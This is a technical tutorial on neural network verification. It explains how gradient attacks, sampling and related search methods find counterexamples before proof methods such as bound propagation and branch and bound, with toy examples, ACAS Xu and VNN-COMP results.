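# Adversarial attacks as a first step in neural network verification

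## What can an attack settle, and what needs a proof?

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, not just on the inputs someone tested. A program that attempts this is called a verifier. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves that no permitted input breaks the requirement or finds an input that does. Proofs usually take a lot of computation, but an input that breaks the requirement, if one exists, can often be found quickly. Many verifiers therefore search briefly for such an input and start on the proof only if the search fails. Researchers call this search an attack, a term from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

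Testing alone is not enough. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017, *Reluplex*) examined an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which 45 small networks could replace in under 3 MB. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such simulations cannot rule out faults in the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the tested points.

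### Instances, specifications and margins

A verifier works on an *instance*, which consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The *specification* defines the allowed input region and the output condition that counts as a violation. A *counterexample* is an input inside the region whose output meets that condition. An instance is *unsafe* if a counterexample exists, whether or not anyone has found it, and *safe* otherwise.

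*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) states the problem in logical notation, where φ is the condition on the inputs, ψ is the condition that the outputs should meet, and N is the network. The property to prove is "for every x, if x satisfies φ then N(x) satisfies ψ". A counterexample is an x that satisfies φ while N(x) fails ψ. VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verifiers that began in 2020, encodes the description of a counterexample rather than the property, so "sat" (the description is satisfiable) means that the instance is unsafe. Competition tables also mark unsafe instances "violated" or "falsified", and they mark safe ones "unsat", "holds" or "verified".

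The most familiar instances concern image classifiers, which compute one score per class and choose the class with the highest score. The allowed region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small ε, and a violation is any image in that region for which the correct class no longer scores highest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark from the competition. It has 100 classes and uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which give the region 3,072 dimensions.

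In ACAS Xu the region has far fewer dimensions, and each is a physical quantity. Each network takes five inputs: the distance from the drone to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for turns of different strength and direction, and here the lowest score determines the advice. One property that Katz and colleagues checked covers the region where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score anywhere in that region.

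Both kinds of requirement can be expressed with a single number, the *margin*, which is positive when the property holds at an input and zero or negative when it doesn't. For the image classifier, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For the oncoming aircraft, it is the "clear of conflict" score minus the lowest score among the four turns. An attack looks for an input in the region where the margin is zero or negative, while a proof has to show that the margin is positive everywhere in the region.

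### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A network with one input and one hidden neuron is enough to see the difference. Let x range over [0, 1] and let the margin be

f(x) = 0.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9).

ReLU, a very widely used activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So f stays at 0.5 until x reaches 0.9, then falls in a straight line, hits zero at x = 0.95 and ends at −0.5 when x = 1. The instance is unsafe, and every x from 0.95 upwards is a counterexample. Its safe twin is the same function raised by one:

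g(x) = 1.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9).

The minimum of g is 0.5, at x = 1.

Suppose that an attack on f tries x = 0.97. The margin there is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the instance is settled. Checking the claim takes one forward pass, that is, one ordinary evaluation of the network, plus a check that 0.97 lies in [0, 1]. It makes no difference whether the attack used gradients, random guesses or luck, and nobody needs to trust the software that ran it. (Rounding can cause disputes when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary, and competitions have rules for that.)

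However long the same attack runs against g, every point it tries has a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, and no number of such points proves that g is safe. For example, if the attack on f had tried only the ten points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, it would have found a margin of exactly 0.5 at each. A network whose margin is 0.5 everywhere would give the same ten margins, yet that network is safe and f is not. Brix and colleagues note that adversarial attacks are not complete, so a failure to find a counterexample does not imply that the property holds.

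Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this asymmetry. Katz and colleagues show that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out in every case. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through or returns 0. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300, allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

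Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, avoided most of those combinations and was still slow. It took about 110 hours in total to prove one property on 41 of the 45 networks, and it timed out on the other four. On another property, which restricts the advice when vertical separation is large, it needed about 11 hours to produce a counterexample. Katz and colleagues note that simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. This single case illustrates why people want to try a quick search before running a slow solver.

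### How a proof covers every input

A proof that g is safe must cover all of [0, 1] at once. *Bound propagation* does this by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's values, layer by layer, over the whole input region. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, in which each layer takes a box of possible values and outputs a box guaranteed to contain every possible result. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) explains that the new box can be computed in closed form for affine layers (multiply and add) and for activations that never decrease, such as ReLU. For the toy networks, the calculation is as follows.

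| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| x − 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 |
| −10·ReLU(x − 0.9) | −1 | 0 |
| f(x) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| g(x) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The lower limit for g is 0.5, which is above zero, so g is safe. This is the standard test. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) states it for classifiers, where a positive lower bound on the margin guarantees a correct prediction on the whole region. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), computing interval bounds for all layers takes as much computation as four evaluations of the network, so proving g safe takes about as much as trying four inputs.

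The lower limit for f is −0.5, which alone doesn't show whether the network is safe. It happens to be the true minimum here, but the limits are generally too wide, so even a safe network can have a negative lower limit. For example, h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3 equals 0.3 everywhere on the same interval. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLU terms as if they could vary independently, so it gives their difference a range of −1 to 1 and h a lower limit of −0.7.

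Better bounds track how each value depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a method that works backwards from the output to produce a linear function a·x + b that lies below the margin throughout the region. Over a box, this function is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its low end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its high end. For h, the two ReLU terms contribute +x and −x, which cancel, so the bound is exactly 0.3. On larger networks this method also loses precision, because it replaces each ReLU whose input could have either sign with linear upper and lower bounds. It also takes more computation than intervals. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, the computation needed to get such bounds for every layer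 grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

A method that stops here is an *incomplete verifier*. It proves some safe instances and answers "unknown" otherwise. *Branch and bound* turns it into a complete one by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounding each of those, which helps because bounds tighten as the region shrinks. With plain intervals, h on [0, 1] has a lower limit of −0.7. On each half of the interval the limit rises to −0.2, and on each quarter to 0.05, so four pieces complete the proof. Splitting the input region works well when there are few inputs. With thousands of pixels it can be quite ineffective, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, split on neurons instead: one subproblem assumes that a particular ReLU's input is negative, the other that it is not. (They also show that splitting neurons with cheap bounds alone does not make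 a verifier complete, because some combinations of assumptions contradict each other and the verifier has to detect this.)

Without an attack, branch and bound needs five halvings to show that f is unsafe on [0, 1]. After the first, the left half has a margin of 0.5 throughout, so it needs no further splitting, but the right half is undecided. The rightmost piece stays undecided until the fifth halving, when it has shrunk to [0.96875, 1] and its upper limit is below zero, which means that every point in it is a counterexample. A single evaluation at x = 1 would have given the same verdict. A procedure that computes only lower limits would never stop, because any piece that contains a counterexample has a lower limit of zero or less, however small the piece becomes. To settle an unsafe instance, a verifier therefore also needs a way to find counterexamples.

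### The usual pipeline

Verifiers therefore combine attacks with proofs. α,β-CROWN, which came first in both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026, is a representative design. Li and colleagues describe its usual pipeline in three stages.

1. **Attack.** The verifier runs projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and after each step moves the result back into the allowed region. It does this for a large batch of starting points, trying to lower the margin. If any point violates the property, the run ends there with the answer "falsified".
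2. **Bound propagation.** If the attack fails, the verifier makes one bounding pass over the whole region without any splitting. A positive lower bound ends the run with "verified". Otherwise the verifier keeps the bounds it has computed for the inner layers and uses them as a starting point for the next stage.
3. **Branch and bound.** The verifier splits the region and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor if necessary. It also repeats the attack on individual pieces, since a counterexample may be easier to locate in a small region. If time runs out before either side wins, the answer is "unknown".

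The *proof stage* consists of the bounding pass and branch and bound. The toy instance f never reaches it. For g, the whole attack stage runs without finding a counterexample, and a single bounding pass then proves the property. Li and colleagues present this order as common practice for control problems, not as a requirement, and other tools arrange the parts differently.

How much time the attack stage can save depends on how many instances are unsafe. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition, finding 47 unsafe and 139 safe. Even a perfect attack could have settled only the unsafe ones, about a quarter of the benchmark. On the safe instances, any time spent attacking reduced the time left for the proof.

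### How the competition scores answers

Most of the available evidence on attacks comes from VNN-COMP, so its rules matter. According to Ladner and colleagues, whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related instances) also sets a time limit for each instance, and the organisers terminate any run that exceeds it. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds for a benchmark of sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for the 32-by-32 colour images and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown", a crash or a timeout scores 0. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Speed earns no bonus, so a counterexample found in the first second scores the same as one found just before the limit.

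In 2021, according to Brix and colleagues, the organisers ran a simple attack themselves and awarded 1 point instead of 10 for each instance where it found a counterexample. They dropped this distinction in 2022, and since then a counterexample found by a basic attack has earned as many points as a hard proof.

The penalty also discourages tools from treating a failed attack as a proof. A tool that answers "safe" without proof, instead of "unknown", gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time (150 divided by 160). One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, gives such answers. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports "unsat" (safe) when the range of outputs it has seen includes no violation. Its description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 instances built from image-generating networks, Ladner and colleagues report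 that it found 10 counterexamples and gave 9 correct "safe" answers and 2 wrong answers, for a total of 190 − 300 = −110 points. The leading tools found 12 counterexamples on that benchmark, so the two wrong answers were most likely unsafe instances that SobolBox had declared safe. If so, 9 of its 11 "safe" answers were right, or about 82%, which is below the 93.75% needed to break even.

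## How does a gradient attack search for a counterexample?

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in α,β-CROWN's usual pipeline, uses the network's derivatives to decide how to change an input.

PGD tries to minimize a number, called the *loss*, while staying inside a given region. Many papers define the loss with the opposite sign and maximize it, which produces the same steps.

### From a specification to a loss

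The simplest loss is the margin itself, because the attack succeeds as soon as the margin reaches zero. When a specification combines several output conditions, the margin has to combine them too. Give each condition that contributes to a violation a number c(x), which is positive while the condition fails and zero or negative once it holds. If several conditions must hold together, the attack still has work to do until the last of them holds, so the margin is the largest of their numbers. If any one of several alternatives would be a violation, the margin is the smallest of theirs. In general,

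L(x) = min over alternatives i of [ max over the conditions k in alternative i of cᵢₖ(x) ].

The margin for the oncoming aircraft is the maximum over four conditions that must all hold at once, while the margin for the image classifier is the minimum over the wrong classes.

Some specifications need both operations. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. From a camera image it computes a steering angle S, in degrees, and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property says that if P is at most 0.1, then S must lie between −5 and 5. There are two ways to break it, one for each direction of turn:

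L = min( max(P − 0.1, 5 − S), max(P − 0.1, S + 5) ).

Suppose P = 0.3 and S = 2 at some image. The alternative with a large positive angle has conditions at 0.2 and 3, so its value is 3. The other alternative has conditions at 0.2 and 7, so its value is 7. The margin is therefore 3.

The gradient of this expression depends only on the condition that currently determines its value, here 5 − S. A small step is therefore chosen to increase the steering angle, regardless of its effect on the collision probability. This is harmless if that condition is the right one to target, but otherwise it can move the attack in the wrong direction.

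Suppose an input x in [0, 1] has correct class A and two rival classes, B and C. A's lead over B is 0.1 + 0.4x, and its lead over C is 1 − 1.2x. B can never overtake A, but C does once x passes about 0.83. At x = 0.4, A leads B by 0.26 and C by 0.52, so an attack that reduces the smallest lead targets B. It lowers x until it reaches x = 0, where A still leads B by 0.1, and finds no counterexample. An attack that reduces only the lead over C raises x to 1 and succeeds from any starting point.

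A *targeted* attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, minimizing the correct class's score minus the target's. This way, a class whose score comes close to the correct class's but can't exceed it doesn't divert the search from another class that might. A 100-class network requires 99 searches.

*CLEVEREST*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a verifier that alternates attacks and proofs on simplified versions of a network. It assumes that the property requires every output yᵢ to exceed some constant cᵢ, and the attack minimises the product of the terms max(yᵢ − cᵢ, 0). The product is zero exactly when at least one output is at or below its limit, which violates the property. The gradient of the product takes every term into account and gives the most weight to the smallest.

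| Loss | Starting points that lead to a counterexample | Chance for a uniformly random start |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | x above 0.56 | 44% |
| Product of the margins | x above 0.29 | 71% |
| Margin over C alone | every x | 100% |

Attacks on image classifiers often use a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Zhao and colleagues point out that cross-entropy does not apply to properties that set lower or upper limits on an output. DroNet's steering angle, for instance, has no correct class.

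### The PGD loop

If the allowed region is a box, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input, one PGD step is

x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇L(x)), l, u ).

The gradient ∇L(x) contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each input. The sign function turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. Clip moves any coordinate outside its interval to the nearest endpoint.

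1. Draw a random starting point inside the box.
2. Run the network on the current point and check the output against the specification. If it is a violation, return the point and stop.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, but with respect to the inputs instead of the weights.
4. Move each input by α in the direction that should lower the loss.
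5. Clip the result to the box and return to step 2.
6. After the permitted number of steps, begin another restart at step 1, or give up if none is left.

Zhao and colleagues describe the box by a centre and a radius for each input. If the first input ranges over [0, 1] and the second over [0.5, 1], the centre is (0.5, 0.75) and the radii are 0.5 and 0.25. This matters because the textbook version of PGD assumes a single radius ε for all inputs. That suits pixels but not an aircraft's speed and angle. (In their listing of the algorithm, each pass through the loop tests a point and then takes a step, so the point that the last step produces goes untested. One extra evaluation would fix that.)

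Step 4 can discard the size of each derivative because the inputs are confined to a box, where moving one input doesn't limit how far the others can move. If the loss were exactly linear, its lowest point would be the corner where every input is at whichever end of its range gives the lower loss. Even an input with a tiny derivative should therefore move all the way. Real networks are linear only in patches, so the attack recomputes the gradient after every step.

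Step 2 checks the specification directly, without using the loss, so a badly chosen loss can make the attack miss counterexamples but not report false ones.

### Step size, number of steps and batching

A run can move each input by at most the sum of its step sizes. On the toy network f, the margin stays at 0.5 up to x = 0.9 and then falls to −0.5 at x = 1. A run that starts at 0.91 and takes ten steps of size α = 0.001 only gets to 0.92, short of the 0.95 it needed to reach. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting α to a quarter of the width of each input's interval, so ten steps can cover more than twice that width.

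MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the manual page for MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, gives a default initial step size of an eighth of the input's allowed interval, with 100 steps and a decay factor of 0.99. For a pixel that may change by 8/255 in either direction, the initial step is 2/255. If the factor applies at every step, the last step is still about 37% of the initial one, so the attack can keep moving until the end but never searches any one area very finely.

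Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every restart and every target. With 64 restarts, 100 steps and the 99 wrong classes of a 100-class problem as targets, that comes to 633,600 pairs of passes. Running them one after another would make the attack slow.

However, only the steps have to happen in order. The restarts and targets are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle them together. The program stacks 64 × 99 = 6,336 copies of the input into a single array, adds up their losses and runs one backward pass on the sum. Since each copy's loss depends only on that copy, each gets the same gradient as it would alone. The attack now takes 100 rounds, each on a large batch. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the inputs occupy about 78 MB in the usual 32-bit format. The values computed inside the network take more memory, and they determine how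 large a batch will fit.

If the batch is too large, the program can split it and process the parts in turn. The default limit in the MathWorks interface is 10⁸ restarts per batch, so in practice the program never splits a batch unless the user lowers the limit. By default, the attack also stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. It may end after a step or two on an easy unsafe instance, but it always runs all 100 steps on a safe one.

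### What restarts achieve on the toy network

The toy f also shows why an attack needs more than one starting point.

With step size α = 0.25, PGD might start at the random point x = 0.92, where the margin is 0.3 and its derivative is −10. The step moves x up to 1.17, and clipping brings it back to 1. The margin there is −0.5, so PGD has found a counterexample after one step.

If the attack starts at x = 0.4, the network's only ReLU is inactive and the derivative is exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so the point stays at 0.4 however many steps the attack takes. The attack can only make progress from a different starting point.

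A uniformly random start lands above 0.9 with probability 0.1, and every such start succeeds. All R restarts fail with probability 0.9^R, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9^R.

This gives 65% for 10 restarts and 99% for 44. The number of restarts needed also depends on how the starting points are distributed. Zhao and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the centre of the box, which makes starts near the edges less likely. If the noise had a standard deviation of a quarter of the interval's width, with starts truncated to the interval, a start would land above 0.9 only about 3.4% of the time, and reaching 99% would take about 135 restarts.

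The gradient helps little in this example. A random guess hits the counterexamples between 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05, so PGD only doubles the chance per attempt. PGD helps more in networks with thousands of inputs, where it can move all of them in a useful direction at once.

### Why real restarts help less

The same formula applies to a benchmark only if every unsafe instance has the same success rate per restart. If that rate is 10%, 44 restarts should break 99% of the instances. But if one instance in ten has a rate of 91% and the other nine have a rate of 1%, the average is still 10%, yet 10 restarts find counterexamples for only 19% of the instances on average, and 44 restarts for 42%. The early restarts settle the easy instance, and the later ones mostly go to instances on which each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

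Differences of this kind are common. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a search without gradients that needed 36 samples to find a counterexample to an ACAS Xu property on one network and 69,740 for the same property on another. The method differs from a gradient attack, but its results show how much difficulty can vary between networks of the same size with the same five inputs.

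Restarts add nothing when an attack is easy enough to succeed on the first run. In an example from *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the classifier-testing library SecML-Torch, a single 20-step PGD run makes a network misclassify all 20 test images. Three further runs do the same.

In a larger comparison, Shriver and colleagues ran several attacks on 100 problems about DAVE, a network that steers a car from camera images with 30,000 input values. No verifier had proved any of these problems safe. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one signed step, found 69 violations. The basic iterative method (BIM), roughly PGD without the random start, found 74 in a single run per problem. PGD, which they restarted until it succeeded or an hour had passed, found 73. Restarting PGD for up to an hour thus gave no visible advantage over one deterministic run of BIM. The comparison is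 imperfect because each attack used its library's default settings. Still, all six methods together found 82 violations, so on this benchmark trying different methods helped more than repeating one.

PGD found the most violations on another of Shriver and colleagues' benchmarks, which tests whether two image classifiers always agree. They suspect that PGD's random starts explain much of this, but they did not test that explanation separately.

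In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang selected hard instances that no verifier could prove safe and that PGD could not break with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for measuring robustness, had also failed on them. If each restart had even a 1% chance of success, all 500 would fail less than 1% of the time. So either the instance is safe or each restart's chance of success is probably well below 1%, and in both cases another 500 restarts would be a poor use of compute.

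For a single instance, the formula still gives the lowest success rate per restart at which a given number of restarts is enough. For a 99% chance of finding a counterexample, 64 restarts (the default in the MathWorks interface) require a rate of at least 6.9% per restart. With 10,000 restarts, the number that MathWorks uses in an ACAS Xu configuration, a rate of 0.05% is enough. That many restarts are practical because the ACAS Xu networks are tiny. On a large image classifier they would take far more computation, so it may be better to improve each restart.

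### Refinements

A PGD run can get stuck for two reasons. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is the product of how the loss changes with the network's outputs and how those outputs change with the input. If the first factor is the problem, a better loss can help. If the outputs don't change with the input, as with the toy f below 0.9, the derivative is zero for any loss computed from them.

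One weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Take four classes with scores 10, 7, 4 and 1, where the first is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.05. Multiply all the scores by ten, which changes no classification, and it drops to about 10⁻¹³, where rounding errors can swamp it. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR; logits are the raw scores) avoids this by dividing the margin by another difference between scores:

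DLR = − (correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, this is −3/6 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The numerator is the ordinary margin. An attack that uses DLR tries to raise it above zero.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity compare these losses on networks trained for robustness. They use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The results below are for a network with 100 classes that classifies 72.58% of unaltered images correctly. The lower this percentage is after an attack, the stronger the attack.

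| Attack (100 steps, one restart) | Images still classified correctly | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Cross-entropy to initialise, then DLR | 39.00% | 215 s |
| The same, with extra initial steps away from an unpromising class | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

Using DLR instead of cross-entropy reduced the number of images that survived the attack by about 10%, or about 4.5 percentage points of the whole test set, with almost no increase in runtime. Using separate targets took nearly six times as long as the best untargeted attack and gained only another 0.13 points. Initialising with DLR and using cross-entropy for the main search was consistently worse than the reverse order, which is the combination in the table. Small gains matter in verification because, if the attack misses an unsafe instance, the proof stage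 will search for a proof that does not exist.

An attack can also diversify its starting points. Random points in a box of pixels may have different pixel values but nearly identical scores. *Output diversification* draws random weights for the scores and takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum, and PGD then starts from the resulting point. Different weights lead to starts with different outputs. MathWorks lists this as an alternative to plain PGD in α,β-CROWN, alone or together with the GAMA loss. The GAMA loss is the margin plus a term that rewards any large change in the class probabilities, and the weight of that term shrinks during the run. Neither method would help an attack on the toy f that starts below 0.9, because every weighting of f's output has zero gradient there.

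Adaptive step sizes can stop an attack from repeatedly overshooting the counterexamples. Suppose the margin is 10·|x − 0.53| − 0.1, which a small ReLU network can compute. The counterexamples lie between 0.52 and 0.54. With α = 0.25, a run that starts at 0.4 jumps to 0.65, then back to 0.4, and keeps alternating until its steps run out. If the attack detects the oscillation and halves α, the next step from 0.4 goes to 0.525, where the margin is −0.05. APGD makes such adjustments automatically. A fixed decay factor also breaks the cycle eventually, but it shrinks the steps on the same schedule whether or not the run is making progress.

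*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* proposes widening the allowed region for part of the run and then restoring it, so that the search can pass through points outside the region to reach a counterexample inside it. On 105 robust models, this attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and cut the time for forward passes by a factor of 38.3 and for backward passes by a factor of 15.9. A verifier using this method would have to test only points inside the original region, since a violation outside it proves nothing about the instance.

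### Adapting other properties to standard attacks

Most published attacks are designed for classifiers and look for an input that changes the predicted class, so they cannot be applied directly to the DroNet property. One solution is to write a suitable loss, as above. Shriver and colleagues instead changed the network so that any attack on classifiers works without modification. Their tool DNNF (deep neural network falsifier) adds layers before and after the original network to turn it into a classifier with two classes, "no violation" and "violation". The construction has four steps.

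1. **Split the violation into alternatives.** DNNF negates the property and rewrites the result as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities that must hold together. Every alternative becomes a separate problem. DroNet's property gives two, one for each direction of turn.
2. **Put the inequalities in a standard form.** Each becomes a·v ≤ b, where v contains the network's outputs and its inputs, so that a condition can refer to either. DNNF replaces a strict inequality such as S < −5 with S ≤ b, where b is the largest number below −5 that the computer can represent.
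3. **Add a layer in front.** It takes a point z whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 and computes l + (u − l)·z for each input. Every box thus becomes the same unit cube. DroNet's 40,000 pixel values already lie between 0 and 1, so in its case this layer changes nothing.
4. **Add two layers behind.** The first has one ReLU per inequality, which computes ReLU(a·v − b), the amount by which the inequality fails. The second has two outputs: the sum of these amounts, and a constant 0.

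The new property is always that the sum exceeds 0 everywhere in the unit cube. One DroNet alternative requires P to be at most 0.1 and S to be below −5. Ignoring the tiny adjustment for the strict inequality, an image with P = 0.3 and S = −2 makes the ReLUs return 0.2 and 3, so the outputs are 3.2 and 0 and the class is "no violation". At P = 0.05 and S = −6, both ReLUs return 0, so both outputs are 0. Because the sum can never be negative, a violation is always an exact tie between the outputs, and the attack has to count a tie as a success. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the new ones do. When an attack finds a counterexample z to one of the new properties, the front layer converts z back into an input for the original network.

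The sum also has a different gradient from the largest-condition loss. At P = 0.3 and S = −2, the sum includes both shortfalls, so a step accounts for both the collision probability and the steering angle. Once a condition holds, its ReLU is 0 and it no longer affects the direction, although a later step may break it again. Flat regions of the original network remain flat. For the toy f, DNNF's construction outputs ReLU(f(x)) and 0, and an attack that starts below 0.9 still gets stuck.

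Shriver and colleagues checked the properties in 17 existing benchmarks and found that the method fully covers 16. The other one concerns a cruise-control system's behaviour over time. Their implementation accepts only boxes as input regions and fully covers 13 of the benchmarks.

In experiments with an hour per problem, the attacks found violations of all ten DroNet properties. The verifiers in the comparison could not run on DroNet because they did not support its structure. On the DAVE problems, the attacks found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. The attacks' running time hardly depended on network size, with a median of 20.2 seconds on a version of DAVE with 10,277 neurons and 20.7 seconds on one with 82,669. The advantage disappeared on the small ACAS Xu networks, where Neurify, one of the verifiers, was often faster than the attacks, though the attacks still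 found three violations that the verifiers had missed. These verifiers date from 2021 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence of how well attacks scale than of how they would perform against current tools.

*DNNV* (2021) describes a framework that uses the same kind of translation to give each verifier the type of property it accepts, such as local robustness for MIPVerify or limits on the outputs for Reluplex. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF outside verification contests. It builds a network from a dataset and then calls DNNF to search that network for violations with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD.

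## When is sampling inputs enough?

The simplest attack draws inputs from the allowed region, runs the network on each one and checks the output against the specification. It needs no gradients, so it doesn't get stuck where the network's output is flat. Its success depends mainly on how much of the region violates the specification.

*Uniform sampling* gives every point in the region the same chance. If counterexamples fill a share v of the region, the formula for restarts applies with v as the success rate, so N independent samples include at least one counterexample with probability

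1 − (1 − v)^N.

On the toy f, the counterexamples run from 0.95 to 1, so the violating share v is 0.05, and 90 samples will include at least one counterexample with probability 99%. When v is small, reaching 99% takes about 4.6/v samples. If v is one in a million, that is about 4.6 million samples, which is practical for a network with a few hundred neurons but slow for a large image classifier.

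### Placing the points better

Random points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points that fills the region evenly. With one input, its first 8 points are the multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 7/8, in a shuffled order, and the same pattern holds for any power of two. The first 32 points therefore include 31/32, or 0.96875, which is a counterexample for the toy f. Thirty-two random points have only an 81% chance of including one.

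*Latin hypercube sampling* divides each input's range into as many equal parts as there are samples and places exactly one sample in each part. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a tool that draws 20 such samples per input. On the toy f, the last of the 20 parts is the interval from 0.95 to 1, so one sample is certain to land there. With several inputs, the guarantee holds for each input separately but not for combinations of them.

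*Corner sampling* sets every input to one end of its range. The toy f's input range has two corners, 0 and 1, and 1 is a counterexample. Corners are a sensible guess because a linear margin reaches its lowest value at a corner. Suppose that a violation requires three particular inputs to lie in the top tenth of their ranges. A uniform sample meets all three conditions with probability 0.001, so a 99% chance of meeting them at least once takes 4,603 samples. A random corner meets them with probability 1/8, so 35 corners are enough for the same chance. But corner sampling misses every counterexample in the interior. The V-shaped margin from the step-size example, 10·|x − 0.53| − 0.1, is −0.1 at x = 0.53 but 5.2 and 4.6 at the two ends of [0, 1].

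### The effect of dimension

Suppose the counterexamples form a box half as wide as the region in every dimension. In one dimension, the box fills half the region, and each additional dimension halves that share.

| Inputs | Violating share | Uniform samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 3.1% | 146 |
| 30 | about one billionth | 4.9 billion |
| 3,072 (a 32-by-32 colour image) | about 2 × 10⁻⁹²⁵ | about 3 × 10⁹²⁵ |

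Spreading the points more evenly doesn't solve this. Cutting each of 30 ranges in half divides the region into 2³⁰ cells, or about 1.07 billion, and N points can reach at most N of them. If the counterexamples fill one cell and nothing indicates which, the chance of hitting it is at most N/2³⁰. Das's rule of 20 samples per input would give 600 samples here, and a chance of less than one in a million. (Das also notes that Latin hypercube sampling itself can become expensive when there are very many inputs.)

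However, the number of inputs alone does not determine what share of the box violates the property. In the example with three critical inputs, the share is 0.001 whether the network has three inputs or 3,000, because any other inputs can take any value. If the counterexamples are all the points on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of the box, they fill half of it in any number of dimensions.

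### A random baseline from 2021

The 2021 competition gives a rough idea of what plain random sampling achieves. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) includes results for an entry called "randgen", which is not one of the twelve participating tools. The paper doesn't describe how randgen draws inputs or how many it draws, but its name and score suggest that it is a random-input baseline. It received one point per counterexample, the reduced rate that year for easily found violations.

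It found 33 counterexamples, 28 of them on ACAS Xu, where the best tools found 47. DNNF, which ran PGD that year, found 41 on the same benchmark. On two benchmarks of image classifiers, randgen found 2 and 1, while the best tools reported 43 and 53. (Tools did not yet have to supply their counterexamples, so some of the reported violations may be wrong.)

This is roughly what one would expect from the effect of dimension, but sampling can still fail on networks with few inputs. In another benchmark, each network took a single number and predicted a position in a database. Randgen found 2 counterexamples there, while α,β-CROWN found 5. Even with one input, counterexamples can fill such a small part of the interval that random samples miss them.

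### How SobolBox refines its samples

SobolBox, Das's successor to BoxRL-NNV, uses samples as starting points for further search. It treats the network as a black box and runs without a GPU. Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 version works.

1. **Read the region.** Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, extracts the limits of each input from the specification.
2. **Sample.** SobolBox evaluates a set of Sobol points. If one of them violates the property, it returns that point and stops.
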